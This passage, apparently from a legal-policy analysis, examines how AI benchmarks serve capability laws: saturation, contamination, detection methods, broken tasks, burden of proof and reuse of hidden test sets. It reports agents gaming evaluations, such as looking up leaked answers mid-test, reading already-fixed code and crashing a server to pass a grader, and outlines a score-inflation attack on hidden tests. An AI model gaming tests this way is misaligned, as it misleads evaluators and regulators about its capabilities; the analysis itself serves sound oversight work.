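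METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached the limit of what it could measure even faster, although its scale has no maximum. It measures the length of each task by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours, however quickly the agent works.

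METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which came out in January, used 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called this set "nearly saturated". On 8 May, a little over three months after *Time Horizon 1.1* came out, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. It also added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

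The limit exists because METR needs enough tasks on which an agent fails to estimate the length at which it fails half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. If an agent completes most of the longest ones, the 50% point depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the data. Even below that limit, the margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction, and other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. If a law set its threshold at 12 hours, a model with a measured horizon of 16 hours would be over it, but a different curve could lower its horizon to 10.4 hours.

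Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule can't detect this kind of saturation, because it checks whether a score is within one point of a ceiling, and a time horizon has no ceiling. A law that used such a scale would need to state the range in which the test is reliable and what happens when a model exceeds it.

METR has since extended its set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present newer results from November and say the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR's older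 tasks had therefore become too easy for models that were still poor at an important part of research work.

### Fixed thresholds

Saturation does much less harm to a legal test with a fixed threshold than these short lifetimes suggest. Suppose a law attaches duties to any model that scores at least 70% on the 198-question benchmark in the earlier example. The leading model scores 96%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is nearly 19 standard errors above the threshold. The fifth-best model, at 93%, is also clearly above it. The regulator can't say with confidence which of the two is better, but it only needs to know whether each one reaches 70%. Provided that contamination has not produced the scores, both models have the capability the law describes, as far as the benchmark measures it.

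Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation isn't always a defect. If a benchmark really measures a well-defined ability, top scores from all the leading models mean that those models have mastered it. The scores are then sufficient evidence for a law that depends on whether models have that ability.

Esposito and Zhang offer a simple model that helps to explain this. In their model, the power of one question to separate leading models is

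d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far contamination or targeted training has spoiled the question. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. A question that is much too easy or much too hard for the leading models therefore tells them apart badly, since they all succeed or all fail. Adding up d over the questions, with weights, gives the benchmark's validity. As c rises, easy questions contribute less and less, and the remaining information comes from a shrinking group of hard ones.

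Esposito and Zhang include c in their formula because they want to compare the leading models. A regulator with a fixed threshold has to distinguish models just above it from models just below it, so the regulator should replace c with T, the capability at the threshold. Because T doesn't change, questions near that difficulty stay equally informative even if every new leading model answers them all correctly. Only contamination makes them less informative.

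The substitution also affects costs. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer people can write and check it. A regulator that follows the frontier has to keep paying for harder questions. A regulator with a fixed threshold has to replace spoiled questions with others of the same difficulty, so rising difficulty should not increase its costs. The paper is theoretical, and its evidence on expert pay comes from a single vendor platform, micro1, so it supports the direction of this effect better than any estimate of its size.

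Both definitions of saturation are based only on the best models, so neither is the right rule for retiring a test with a fixed threshold. A regulator that applied either mechanically could retire a trigger test that still correctly separated models above the threshold from those below it.

### Higher tiers and relative thresholds

This changes if the law has a second tier with heavier duties for more capable models. If that tier starts at 95%, it includes the model that scored 96% but not the one that scored 93%, although the gap between them is only 1.3 standard errors. The two might swap places if the test were run again with different questions of the same kind. Using ten times as many questions of the same difficulty would help, because the same gap would then be more than four standard errors. But no number of easy questions can separate two models that both answer nearly all of them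 correctly, and no score on the benchmark could mark the start of a tier for models twice as capable as today's.

Near the top of the scale, scores also depend heavily on faults in the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, contamination and ambiguous questions. If four of 198 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers. Such faults could decide whether a model meets a threshold of 98%, but they hardly matter at 70%.

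A relative threshold, such as the EU AI Act's "match or exceed" standard, has the same weakness from the start. Suppose the yardstick is the model with 96% and a provider's model scores 93%. The provider's model falls short if matching requires at least the same score, but qualifies if matching only requires a score that is not reliably lower. The Act does not specify which reading applies.

The choice would matter most when a provider contests its classification, because the provider has to prove its case. On the first reading, its model would only have to miss one more question than the yardstick. On the second, the model would have to score about 91% or less for the difference from 96% to be reliable at the 95% level. As a benchmark saturates, more models' scores fall in the narrow band where the two readings give opposite answers. The index of Akhtar and colleagues is useful here because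 it measures this concentration of scores, whereas the one-point rule could keep the benchmark in place long after comparisons with the leading models had become unreliable.

### Ruling a dangerous capability out

Saturation is most serious for a clearance test, which is supposed to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Developers usually can't test the dangerous act itself, so they give the model easier tasks that anyone capable of the act should manage. A model that fails these tasks very probably lacks the capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Once every new model gets a high score, the test can't clear any of them.

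Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic had set scores on benchmark tasks below which a model plainly could not do the job. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.6 "roughly reached" those scores. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on its impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools.

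The employee survey is evidence, possibly better evidence than the benchmark scores. But the employees worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, and some of them thought the model might already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful supporting software. On one automated test, experimental software of this kind more than doubled the model's result with Anthropic's standard setup. A regulator would find it hard to check the employees' impressions, or to repeat the survey and expect the same answer.

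The card includes a similar warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made critical errors that left the resulting protocols unworkable, so the company judged it below the relevant threshold. The company added that clearly showing a model to be below the threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its existing methods.

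Anthropic said that the model had saturated all the company's current hacking tests and that it could no longer use them to track progress. The scores show that the word was used loosely. The model solved nearly every task in Cybench, but with 30 attempts at each. On CyberGym, with one attempt, it scored 66%, which is far below the ceiling and would not count as saturation under the one-point rule. The company seems to have had a wider concern, because its staff had seen the model do things that the tests did not capture. If a law required developers to report "saturation" without defining it, nobody could compare their reports.

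Later cards rely more on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to its Claude Mythos 5 in AI research and was not close to substituting for its research staff. Such a comparison can show that a new model adds little to existing risk, but it can't show that a capability is absent unless someone has established that the older model lacks it. If that finding also rested on judgement, each new comparison has the same uncertainty.

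One company made all these statements, in its own documents and under its own policy. They are credible evidence that the tests had failed, because a developer gains nothing by admitting that its tests can no longer clear its model. They are weaker evidence about whether the models were safe.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it responded to its own uncertainty by promising a report on the risk of sabotage by every more capable model, to the standard its policy required above the research threshold. It wanted compliance not to depend on a difficult and subjective decision about whether a model had crossed that threshold. A statute could fairly easily do the same by applying the duties of the higher tier whenever the approved test can no longer rule the capability out. The developer would then have a reason to help produce a harder test, since only a harder test could release it from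 those duties.

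## How does contamination change a score, and can it be proved?

A high score shows that a model has a capability only if the model did not get it by having seen the answers. Suppose a model has met a share k of a test's questions, and meeting a question raises its chance of a correct answer by g on average. Its score is then too high by

e = k × g.

If a model has already seen 10% of a test's questions, and this raises its accuracy on them by 30 percentage points, its overall score is 3 points too high. Investigators can often find out something about the share of questions the model has seen. The gain is harder to establish, because they would need to know how the same model would have done on those questions if it had never seen them.

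### Questions in the training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's score changes when a public test gets into its training text. They trained small models from scratch on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the score, but at about 100 copies scores jumped to near the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, which showed that the models had memorised solutions without getting better at mathematics.

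After a model had been trained on the questions, further training on fresh text reduced the gain, and so did a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In heavily contaminated models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40. The largest model in the study had only 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than any model a law is likely to cover, so the figure of 100 copies does not apply to frontier models. But since g varies this much in small models, there is little reason to expect it to be constant in large ones.

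### Close copies

A developer can remove every exact copy of a test from its training data and still train on equivalent questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such close copies in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a copy if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They found copies of 76% of the questions in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, both programming tests.

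They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had never seen. In a more realistic mixture, with four close copies in every 10,000 training items, accuracy on unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. A related set of detective puzzles showed no gain, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those, so they are a weak check. The researchers had found no copies of MuSR in Olmo 3's actual training data. The experiment therefore shows that close copies can raise a score, but not how much they had raised Olmo 3's own.

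These results seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models gained nothing on altered questions. The difference is probably due to training. Schaeffer's tiny models trained repeatedly on the same text, while Olmo 3, with about 7 billion parameters, trained on worked reasoning written by a stronger model and could learn a method for that type of puzzle. If frontier models behave more like Olmo 3, which seems plausible, the formula above is too simple, because contamination also raises scores on questions outside the share k.

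It is then debatable whether the score is wrong, because the model can solve puzzles of that type. If a statute defined the capability as solving exactly those puzzles, the score would be accurate. But capability laws are usually meant to cover something wider, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that the gains mostly did not extend to related tests.

### Answers found while the test is running

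An agent with web access can also look up the answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues checked the logs of three search agents made by Perplexity. On about 3% of questions in three well-known tests, the agents had retrieved a copy of the test, with answers, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In some logs, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

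On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the share was 3.4%. If the 15% means percentage points, the effect on the whole score was about half a point, which matters only to a model very near a threshold. But scores fell further when the researchers limited searches to pages older than the test, which suggests that sites other than Hugging Face also contained leaked answers.

Older tests have had longer to spread online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions, mainly with an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. For MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those right, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which its searches found addresses linked to the test but neither the question nor the answer. A gain of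 13 points on a quarter of the questions adds about 3 points to the overall score. A commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set.

This route is the most serious one for agents, partly because the usual precautions do not prevent it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, calls it "solution contamination" and notes that it can occur even when a test is newer than the model. Clean training data and newly written questions therefore do not rule it out once the answers are online. Removing web access is not always possible either, since some tasks need it. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, CAISI gave agents internet access so that they could install the programs they needed, and OpenAI's o3 used it to read later versions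 of the code in which somebody had already fixed the fault.

More capable agents may also be better at finding answers online. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI caught only o3 (one case) and GPT-5 (three cases) succeeding this way, which is only weak evidence. Changes to the web create a further problem for regulators. The same model could score higher in June than in January because more people had posted solutions in between.

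### What can detectors establish?

The standard check for training contamination is to look for text overlap. A developer searches its training data for every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scan of all the training data against 208 tests. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched. Small shares can still matter, since the mixture that raised MuSR scores by 10 points or more contained only 0.04% close copies. The developers removed matches only for the 18 tests on which they report results. A regulator that used one of the other 190 would be testing models whose training data still contained any matches the scan had found.

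Finding a test question in the training data is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but finding no match is only weak evidence that it was not. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the close copies they had found, no single filter caught more than 6.5%. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) notes that simple overlap checks also miss translated questions. Filters can even miss exact copies. The Olmo team had screened its data, yet at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, remained word for word in one of its training sets until outsiders noticed and the team corrected the error.

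Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so some search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked up 513 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and flagged 13.8% because the exact answer and much of the question appeared in the search results. This shows that a developer could have collected those questions, but not that a particular model trained on them.

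Canary strings make the search easier. Test creators put a unique random string in the test's files, and AI developers agree to discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has trained on a document that contained it, which could be the test or just a page that quoted the string. Filtering for the string doesn't remove copies of the questions that lack it.

A more careful version of the idea gives proof. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) recommends choosing the string at random from a large set of candidates and publishing only that one. With 1,000 candidates, if the model later assigns the published string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. The regulator has to choose the string this way before publication, because comparison strings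 added afterwards would not be convincing.

Membership inference is a weaker method. It uses a model's behaviour, usually the probability it assigns to a text, to guess whether that text was in its training data. It is hard to know what probability the model would have assigned without training on the text. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed that most such methods perform poorly when very few false positives are allowed. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined an auditor presenting such evidence to a judge or jury. The accused company could respond by showing that the method also flags similar texts that were never in the training data.

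Newer training methods have made contamination harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models trained to reason at length and found that the detectors became less accurate, often doing little better than chance. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that older detectors also performed near chance on questions used in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for correct answers. The paper's own method does better, but a court should give little weight to a negative result from any of these detectors.

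### The question-order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to control the rate of false accusations. In many tests the order of the questions is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order, whereas a model that trained on it may have memorised that order. The tester computes how probable the model finds the whole file, shuffles the questions, and repeats the calculation m times. If r of the shuffled files are more probable than the original, then

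p = (r + 1) / (m + 1).

When none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the original, p is 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would produce a result this extreme only one time in 100. Much smaller values would require millions of shuffles, so the researchers divided the file into blocks, compared the original with shuffles within each block, and combined the results.

They checked the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained on ten tests. It reliably detected tests that appeared ten or more times in the training data, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They found little sign of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to other models and tests, with a strict cut-off of p below 0.001, and reported contamination in all but one.

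The regulator can set the cut-off according to how many pairs of models and tests it checks. If it checks 50 models against 20 tests and all 1,000 pairs are clean, a cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 50 false alarms, and 0.001 would produce about one. It also has to make sure the order of the questions is arbitrary, which it can do by shuffling them before publication. If a file groups similar questions together, a model might assign a higher probability to that order without having seen it.

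The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which a provider may not offer. It is designed to detect accidental contamination and can miss reordered copies, reworded copies and single questions. It also does not estimate g. Ten copies were enough for detection in this experiment but barely changed scores in the smaller models of Schaeffer and colleagues. A provider's score could therefore be sound even if the method shows that its model was exposed to the test.

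### Fresh parallel tests

A fresh parallel test examines the score directly by comparing a model's results on the original questions with its results on new ones of the same type and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of arithmetic word problems modelled on the public set GSM8K and introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Han and colleagues cite it as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

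The comparison is valid only if both sets of questions are equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues examined the common belief that a model is contaminated if it does worse on material published after its training data ends. They found that this pattern depended heavily on how the questions were written, with questions generated by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions from the same documents giving very different results. One remedy is to run both sets on models known to be uncontaminated. If an uncontaminated model scores 2 points lower on the new set and the suspect model scores 8 points lower, about 6 points of the suspect model's drop need an explanation other than difficulty.

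Scores on small question sets also vary more by chance. If a model scores 70% on an old set of 198 questions and 62% on a new set of the same size, the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points, so the 8-point gap is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error is 2.1 points and the same gap is clearly significant.

Spiesberger and colleagues' results weaken this method in one respect. If training on close copies raises scores on unseen questions of the same type, it will also raise them on the fresh set, and the gap between the two scores will understate the inflation. A drop on fresh questions is therefore good evidence that the old score was inflated, but an unchanged score does not fully rule out inflation. A second test of the same ability in a different format would help detect it.

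### Broken tasks

Contamination raises scores, while a broken task usually lowers them by rejecting correct work. Both can occur in the same test and partly cancel out, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, chosen from the full 500 because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the marking script required details of the solution that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% it checked for features the task had not asked for. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500.

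To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the human programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. GPT-5 could see the fix while it asked, so a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed it. Text recovered this way is much better evidence of exposure than a probability score. But OpenAI was auditing rivals' models as well as its own, and it did not estimate how many points the exposure added to scores.

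The flaws made exposure more valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the script required a parameter the task did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed it knew the parameter from the program's release notes. A model that had never seen that material would have had to guess. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the whole test, though some of the successes may have been good guesses.

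OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about one person's audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

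Some of these faults raise scores. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the script checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. About 180 other tasks had a different fault. A model that failed all 180 could score at most 75.4%, but OpenAI gives the top pass rate as 80.3%, so a leading model passed at least 36 of them. It may have guessed well or copied solutions, or the engineers may have been too severe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

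Agents can also fool a marking script without having seen any answer. Hamin and Edelman call this "grader gaming" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They report it in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs on one hacking test, where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Agents found answers online in only 0.3% of the logs on Cybench.

Correcting for only one of these errors could make a score less accurate. Suppose 30% of the tasks in a trigger test reject correct work and the threshold is 75%. A model that does everything right scores 70% and escapes the duties. A model can reach the threshold only if it has seen the answers, exploited the grading script or guessed the hidden requirements. If a regulator removed the effect of contamination but left the broken tasks in place, the test could exempt every model.

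### Who should have to prove it?

The provider will be the one to allege contamination on a trigger test. On a clearance test, where a high score shows compliance, it will be the regulator or a rival. These parties do not have equal access to the evidence.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and filter reports | The provider | Whether the data contained the questions or close copies |
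| Logs of the test run | Whoever ran the test | Which answers the model looked up |
| The model's probabilities | The provider and anyone it gives access | Whether the model memorised the published file |
| Scores on fresh questions | Anyone who can write them and run the model | How much of the score remains |

A provider that tests its own model has almost everything in the table. Outsiders found the errors in Olmo 3 because its developers had published the data, which few frontier developers do. Searching for close copies does not take much computing by a provider's standards. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes of text, including 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data, in about two days on eight high-end chips.

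On a trigger test, the burden of proof should therefore fall on the provider, which wants the score set aside and has the means to show why. The EU AI Act already places the burden on providers that contest their classification. The provider should have to show that the model scores below the threshold without the contamination. Proof of exposure alone should not be enough, because a provider could then train its model on the public questions, disclose this and escape its duties, however capable the model was.

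A clearance test needs a different rule, because a challenger without the training data could almost never prove its case. The law could grant clearance only if the provider files a scan of its training data and keeps full logs. A challenger would first have to produce some initial evidence, such as a very low p-value on the question-order test, a verbatim answer extracted from the model or a reliable drop on fresh questions. This would keep out rivals who had only a suspicion. The provider would then have to show that its score held up. The standard for the initial evidence can be fairly low, since a needless retest does much less harm than clearing an unsafe model.

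Logs can settle a dispute over search-time contamination question by question. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and recommends using AI tools to search the logs. These tools also miss cases. On one medical set, the detector built by Wang and colleagues found 83.3% of the leaked answers that human reviewers had identified, with no false alarms. A legal rule should therefore treat the detector's count as a minimum.

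### Drop, discount or retest

The simplest remedy, when logs show exactly which answers the agent looked up, is to drop the affected questions and score the rest. But the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set. On MedQA, another of the medical sets, Tongyi Deep Research scored 88.0% on questions where its searches led to sites that host or copy such tests, and 92.8% on the others. Leaked answers should have made the first score higher. The agent probably searched more on questions it found hard, in which case dropping them would raise its score. Dropping questions is even less reliable for training contamination, because training on close copies of some test questions also improves results on questions that were not in the training data.

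Discounting keeps all the questions and subtracts an estimate of e. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* does this for MMLU's science and technology questions. It multiplies the model's accuracy by the share of contaminated questions, 18.1%, and then by 0.4, and concludes that scores are about 5.4 points too high. The 0.4 comes from earlier work on other models, not from measuring this one. With 0.2 the discount would be 2.7 points, and with 0.8 it would be 10.8. The MATH experiments don't support a fixed factor, since the gain ranged from almost nothing to nearly the full score depending on the number of copies. In one training comparison in *MultiSynt/MT*, removing matching text made no consistent difference to results. A discount might help decide whether a dispute is worth pursuing, but a provider just above or below a threshold could always find a defensible factor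 that put it on the side it wanted.

Retesting on fresh questions is the best of the three when the result is close to the threshold. It measures the score directly, needs no access to training data, and gives the same result whether the contamination was deliberate or accidental. It also lets the regulator leave out broken tasks. However, somebody has to write questions of matching difficulty, and each use reveals a little of their content.

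Retesting an agent also requires closing off the web. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated environments in which the agent cannot reach copies of the test, along with open search logs. For tasks that need the web, blocking specific sites is a partial substitute, though Han and colleagues' experience with Hugging Face suggests that no list of such sites will ever be complete. Even an isolated environment can contain answers. CAISI once discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench challenge accidentally left in one of the task's configuration files.

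## How long does a hidden test set stay useful?

Retesting works only while the questions are new to the model, so a regulator needs a held-out test set, meaning questions that it keeps from developers and the public. The set becomes less useful even if nobody outside sees a question, because the developer learns from each reported score which changes to its model helped.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a clearance test with 500 hidden questions. The developer adjusts the training, resubmits and gets 71%, so it keeps the adjustment. The next adjustment lowers the score to 69%, so the developer drops it. After fifty rounds, the developer has kept the adjustments that raised the score on these 500 questions. Some made the model better at the subject, while others just happened to help on this sample, an effect researchers call adaptive overfitting.

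By 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes such reporting as a slow leak of information about the test, and says the organisers acknowledged the risk.

### How large can the error get?

If the developer chooses all its models before it sees any score, the error stays modest. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result for k such models and n questions drawn at random from a larger pool. The probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% gives

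ε = √[ln(2k/0.05) / (2n)].

With 500 questions, ε is 6.1 percentage points for one model and 10.3 points for a thousand models. The formula is cautious because it holds for any true score. For a single model near 70%, the usual 95% margin is 4 points. The number of models has little effect on ε because it is inside a logarithm, but the number of questions has more. With ARC Prize's 100 tasks and 10,000 scores, ε would be 25 points.

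This protection fails when each submission depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate it with an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. On each question, give the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set of answers scored slightly above chance by luck, and the majority vote combines these small gains. The resulting bias can grow like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. On 500 questions, a normal approximation gives a final score of about 60% after 100 submissions and 79% after 1,000, although the developer has learned nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. Rounding the scores to whole percentages doesn't help, because the attack needs them only to within 1/√n, or 4.5 points.

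The attack works even if the developer can't see the questions, because each submitted model could choose its answers by applying a fixed random rule to the wording of each question. A regulator that inspected such a model would notice, and random answers to open-ended tasks are almost always wrong. But ordinary tuning can also take advantage of chance gains in score, though less efficiently.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

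Under the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, the regulator withholds small changes in the score. It records the developer's best result so far. If a new submission beats that result by more than a set step, the regulator reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it reports the old score again. With a step of 5 points, a developer can get only about 20 new scores, however often it submits.

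A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically. It compares the new and old models question by question and requires an improvement of more than one standard error. If two models differ on 10% of 500 questions, the step is about 1.4 points. Blum and Hardt attacked this version on a simulated test with 4,000 labels and found only a small bias, whereas ordinary score reporting quickly became inaccurate. When they applied it to 1,785 real contest submissions, the ranking barely changed.

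A regulator with a few hundred questions can't rely on the Ladder's mathematical guarantee. For 500 questions and 100 submissions, the guarantee for the fixed-step version allows an error of more than 40 points, whatever the step. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small test sets. And because the Ladder repeats the best earlier score, a worse model submitted after one that passed would also pass, so the method suits a public ranking better than a decision about a particular model.

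*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced the reusable holdout, in which the developer has a practice set and the regulator has a hidden set of the same kind. For each submission, the regulator compares the model's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a small, slightly randomised tolerance, the regulator reports the practice score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy reports, it stops answering submissions.

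Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 hidden examples with random labels, so no method could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who used the hidden set to choose 500 variables and then measured accuracy on the same set got over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true value. The formal guarantee is again far too demanding, requiring about 5.5 million questions for 100 submissions, an accuracy of 5 points and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. Random noise would also be hard to defend in a legal decision, since it could cause a provider to fail.

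### Reporting only "above" or "below"

A regulator with a legal threshold only needs to report whether a model scored above or below it. That result reveals at most one bit of information, while an exact score on a 500-question test, which has 501 possible values, reveals about 9 bits.

Dwork and colleagues analyse yes-or-no replies of this type, including whether a model's accuracy reaches a given level. Their argument, like Blum and Hardt's, counts all the models that a developer might submit after every possible sequence of replies. That count takes the place of k in the formula. For ten submissions and 500 questions, the results are:

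| What the regulator reports | Models to count | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| "Below" until the first pass, when testing ends | 10 | 7.7 points |
| "Above" or "below" every time | 1,023 | 10.3 points |
| The exact score every time | about 2 × 10²⁴ | 24 points |

In the first row, the developer continues only after a "below", so it could have planned the whole sequence beforehand and is no better off than if it had fixed all ten models in advance. The bounds are worst cases, and an actual developer would usually do much less damage. The regulator loses the benefit if it also lists the failed tasks or breaks the result down by topic. It can still record exact scores and publish them after it retires the questions.

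### How often does the worst case happen?

Researchers have reused public test sets for years with less harm than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to make new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that had been used intensively for almost a decade. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set, but their ranking hardly changed.

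Each point that models gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new set, and each point on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. If developers had merely tuned their models to the old photographs, the newer models should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the new sets to slightly harder photographs. When they used only the easiest candidate photographs, they recovered almost exactly the original scores.

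This is reassuring for a relative threshold but less so for an absolute one. On Recht and colleagues' fitted line, a score of 75% on the old ImageNet set corresponds to about 63% on the new one. A regulator that replaced the photographs but kept a 75% threshold would have accidentally raised the standard.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) could separate overfitting from difficulty more cleanly because it studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform that normally splits each test at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and the other part decides the winner. Even among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one point. The exceptions mostly had splits that were not random or very small test sets, including one with only 90 examples in the public part. Roelofs and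 colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether limiting reuse makes tests more reliable.

That conclusion doesn't transfer well to a legal test. Kaggle limited how often contestants could resubmit, so the data can't show what happens without limits. Contestants also gained little from overfitting the public part, because the private part decided the winner. A provider taking a clearance test, by contrast, would get its permission from its score on the reused questions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on data about the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led nearly 2,000 participants on the public ranking but finished eighth.

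Blum and Hardt suggest that such cases are rare because a researcher who only checks whether a new model is well above the previous best is effectively using the Ladder voluntarily. Ordinary development will therefore probably distort a regulator's accuracy measurements by a point or so, and limits on reuse are mainly needed against providers that deliberately tune to the test.

### Choosing the luckiest version

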